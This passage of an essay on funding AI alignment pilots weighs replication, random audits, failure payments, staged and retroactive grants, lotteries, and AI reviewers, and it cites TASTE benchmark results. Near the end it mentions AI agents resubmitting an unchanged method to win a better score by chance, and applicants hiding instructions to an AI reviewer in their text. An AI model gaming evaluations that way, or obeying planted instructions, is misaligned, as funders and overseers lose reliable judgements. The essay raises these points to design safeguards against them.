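Repeating all 62.5 positive pilots at $50,000 each would cost about $3.1 million. For the stricter funder, who pays $1 million for a full project and values a good direction at $5 million, this is money well spent:

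| What the funder relies on | Follow-on grants | Good directions funded | Gain or loss after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pilots | 25 | 7 | $5 million gain |
| Pilots oversold at the 50% rate | 0 | 0 | $5 million loss |
| Oversold pilots, repeated by honest outsiders | about 17 | about 6 | $4.9 million gain |
| Oversold pilots, repeated by outsiders who oversell at the same rate | 0 | 0 | $8.1 million loss |

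When honest outsiders repeat a pilot, the funder gains almost as much as it would if every team were honest. The outsiders' incentives matter because if they exaggerate as much as the first team, two positive reports still mean only an 18% chance of success (last row), which is below the funder's 20% minimum.

The calculation also assumes that the two teams' errors are independent. Rerunning the first team's code on the same questions would catch a false number but not a badly chosen test, such as one a model can pass by refusing every request. Outsiders should therefore use new tasks and, where they can afford it, a different model. The inventors of the weak-to-strong method learned more from trying it on a commercial model than they would have from rerunning the original test.

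A team can protect its pilot results from scrutiny by leaving out details that outsiders need to replicate them, then blaming a failed replication on the outsiders' incompetence. The funder can reduce this risk by making complete code a condition of renewal and letting the team comment on the replication plan before work starts. Outsiders can also be biased, since overturning a popular result may bring them more attention than confirming it, so the funder should pay them the same amount whatever they find.

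### Random audits

Audits are cheaper because the funder examines only some of the reports, and the chance of an audit can still discourage the rest of the teams from exaggerating. Suppose exaggeration is worth $100,000 to a team, perhaps because it raises the team's chance of winning a $600,000 grant by one-sixth. If an auditor catches the team, it loses future funding worth $400,000 and does not get the $100,000. Exaggeration stops paying when:

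> audit probability > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

Here that is $100,000 ÷ $500,000, or 20%. At that rate the team has an 80% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 20% chance of losing $400,000, so it breaks even on average.

If an expert spends 20 hours on each audit at $150 an hour, auditing 20 of the 100 pilots would cost $60,000, about 1% of what the funder spent on them. The auditor would compare the report with the original application, check the experiment logs for tasks or versions the team did not mention, and try a stronger baseline. To cut costs further, the funder could send every grantee a short form listing the goals from its application, on which the grantee would mark the ones it met. Auditors could then check a random sample of the forms.

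The 20% rate is too low if auditors miss some of the exaggeration. If they notice only half of it, the funder has to audit 40% of teams. The rate may also be too low for a team that will break up without the grant, because that team may care little about its future reputation. If the penalty is worth only $50,000 to its members, the audit rate must be above 67%. Audits therefore work least well on the teams under the most financial pressure.

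Audits can also punish honest teams by mistake, because people can disagree about what counts as exaggerating an ambiguous result. If auditors check 20% of teams and wrongly flag one in 20 of the honest teams they check, they will punish one in every 100 honest teams. Progression criteria make these mistakes less likely, because auditors can check whether the team reported the agreed measure instead of judging the report's tone.

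Nobody appears to have tried random audits on alignment pilots. Audits could make grantees less frank, as some World Bank staff became when they knew that reviewers would grade their reports. A funder could limit this risk by auditing only written renewal applications, so that grantees can still admit problems in informal calls.

### Paying teams that report failure

Penalties discourage overselling, but a funder can also make it easier for a team to admit that its pilot failed. It could promise a few months' pay to any team whose pilot meets its stopping rule. The members would then have time to write up the result and look for other work, and less reason to describe a failed pilot as promising.

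In the audit example, paying $30,000 to each team that honestly reports failure lowers the audit rate at which exaggeration stops paying from 20% to 14%. If all 100 teams were honest, 75 would report a negative result, and these payments would total $2.25 million. The stricter funder would still come out $2.75 million ahead after all costs, compared with a $5 million loss when half of the teams without a positive result oversell.

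A team could easily game the payment by running a weak pilot. The small safety-test pilot described earlier would miss a real 2-point gain about 93% of the time, so the funder would learn almost nothing from a null result. The funder should pay only for a clear null, meaning one from a test good enough to have found the effect the team hoped for. Suppose the lie-detection team measures a gain of −1 point with a standard error of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 2, which rules out the 5-point gain the team needed. With a standard error of 4 points, the interval would run from about −9 to 7, which doesn't rule out that gain.

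A prize for the best null results would cost less than paying every team, and it would reward the write-ups that other researchers find most useful. But a team can't rely on winning a prize when its money for salaries runs out next month. In the American survey programme, most researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result either expected no journal to want it or had moved on to other work. A prize might persuade those who expected no journal to be interested, but those who had moved on would need paid time.

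### Paying in stages

Many funders pay for large projects in stages, which limits their losses if the work goes badly. But if each new payment depends on a good result, the team has a reason to oversell at every stage.

The largest recent example in alignment uses a different trigger. Resolution, the organisation that Timaeus joined, describes its 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving as a base of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Almost a third of the money is conditional, but not on what the organisation's researchers discover. The grant's stated purpose is to speed up progress towards alignment methods that people can trust more, or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

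An advantage of this arrangement is that a researcher who finds a serious obstacle can report it without putting the $52 million at risk, at least under the announced conditions. Theoretical work may also take years to produce a result that anyone could sensibly use as a target. But the conditions include no planned point at which Coefficient Giving would reduce the grant if the research were disappointing. Hiring success and computing needs are also measures a grantee can influence, for example by lowering its hiring standards or running more experiments than it needs.

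Resolution will still have reason to look successful later, because it plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has demonstrated success with research partly automated by AI. The process from first conversation to confirmation took six weeks, so Coefficient Giving will do much of its learning about Resolution's research after making the main commitment. An independent review of the first year's work, with published questions, could inform later funders without putting the current money at risk.

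Schmidt Sciences takes the opposite approach and makes later years of funding depend on the progress a team reports towards its goals. A third option would suit pilots better. The funder could make the next payment depend on whether the team ran the agreed test properly and published the result, and pay the same amount whatever the result. It could then decide separately whether to scale up, based on whether outsiders had repeated the result. A team could still try to meet the first condition with a careless experiment, so someone would have to check its quality.

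### Paying afterwards, or drawing lots

Retroactive funding rewards work after it has proved useful, so the funder can look at what happened instead of relying on a team's forecast. If other researchers adopt a team's lie-detection probe, for example, the funder might pay the team for the original pilot. Adoption is better evidence than a confident report, particularly if those researchers would have abandoned the probe had it not worked.

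Teams have to pay salaries before they receive any reward for a successful pilot. If a pilot costs $50,000 and one in ten succeeds, the reward for a success must be at least $500,000 for teams to break even on average, and more if they dislike risk. Few small teams can afford nine failures. An investor could pay for the pilots in return for a share of any reward, but would then have the same reason as the team to promote weak results.

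Retroactive funding also lets a team oversell later, by exaggerating what a pilot has led to instead of what it will lead to. Manifund's valuation of its first grant to Timaeus depended heavily on its assumptions, and a team hoping for a reward would argue for the most generous ones. Null results are even harder to reward, because their value lies in the projects that other people did not start. Retroactive funding is therefore most useful as an extra reward for tools and tests that others already use, and is a poor substitute for funding the pilot up front.

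In a partial lottery, the funder rejects the weak applications and draws the winners at random from the rest. A team that is good enough to pass the first cut gains nothing by claiming to be the best, and the funder no longer favours the pilot with the luckiest results.

Drawing at random from the top pilots also discards useful information. Suppose a funder has ten pilots whose true gains vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, each measured with a standard error of 4. If it picks the pilot with the highest result, the true gain will on average be 2.8 points above the average pilot's, and the reported gain will be 4.9 points too high. If it draws one of the top five at random, the overstatement falls to 2.4 points, but the true advantage also falls, to 1.3. A funder that can shrink the estimates correctly would do better to pick the highest result and expect a smaller gain than the pilot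 reported.

A lottery can also shift the temptation to exaggerate to teams just below the cutoff for the draw. A small exaggeration gains little for a team in sixth place if the funder picks only the best of ten, but it can raise the team's chance from zero to one in five if the funder draws one winner from the top five. Teams might also enter several versions of one idea to improve their odds. The funder can prevent that by limiting each team to one entry, but it still needs an honest way to decide who enters the draw. Lotteries make most sense when the surviving applications are so close that ranking them is mostly guesswork.

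### Whether AI reviewers can help

Audits and repetition are expensive mainly because they take expert time, and AI reviewers could make both cheaper. But the most relevant test so far suggests that AI models' overall judgement of alignment research is poor. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would be right on half. The paper estimates that other researchers would agree on 77%.

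To build the test, Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. An AI model wrote 135 proposals answering 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used only pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart.

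That filtering matters for funders because the researchers often disagreed about the rest. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. After discussion, they matched 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. A human panel's verdict on two similar proposals may therefore be little better than chance, and the 77% figure for people applies to the easier comparisons.

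The comparison between humans and models is also less direct than the headline figures suggest. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had talked over their judgements. One of the researchers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

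A funder could reduce some of the models' mistakes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so an AI reviewer should see every pair in both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it came from, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. An AI reviewer might similarly overrate an application that closely follows a funder's call.

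Skill at other tasks does not guarantee good judgement here. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, later reported that scores decline over time once the test no longer allows a particular shortcut, and that OpenAI's models fall below chance. He suggested that the models may have a different research philosophy from the people who wrote the answers. A score reliably below chance points to consistent disagreement, since guessing would get about half the pairs right. But each model's score on the original test was uncertain by about 10 points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

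TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have worked. It also uses proposals, whereas a funder considering a renewal can examine results. AI may be better suited to some of the work of examining results than to judging proposals.

An AI reviewer could compare a report with the original application and list every measure, task and baseline that changed. This requires careful reading more than good taste, and a person can check each item on the list in minutes. If the reviewer had access to the code, it could also rerun the lie-detection experiment on new questions. People would still make the decision about the $600,000.

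Applicants will have the same tools, so a team could revise its draft against the funder's AI reviewer until the score stops rising, much as some AI agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance. The team could also hide instructions to the reviewer in the text. Polishing the wording helps much less when the reviewer runs the team's code on tasks the team has never seen.
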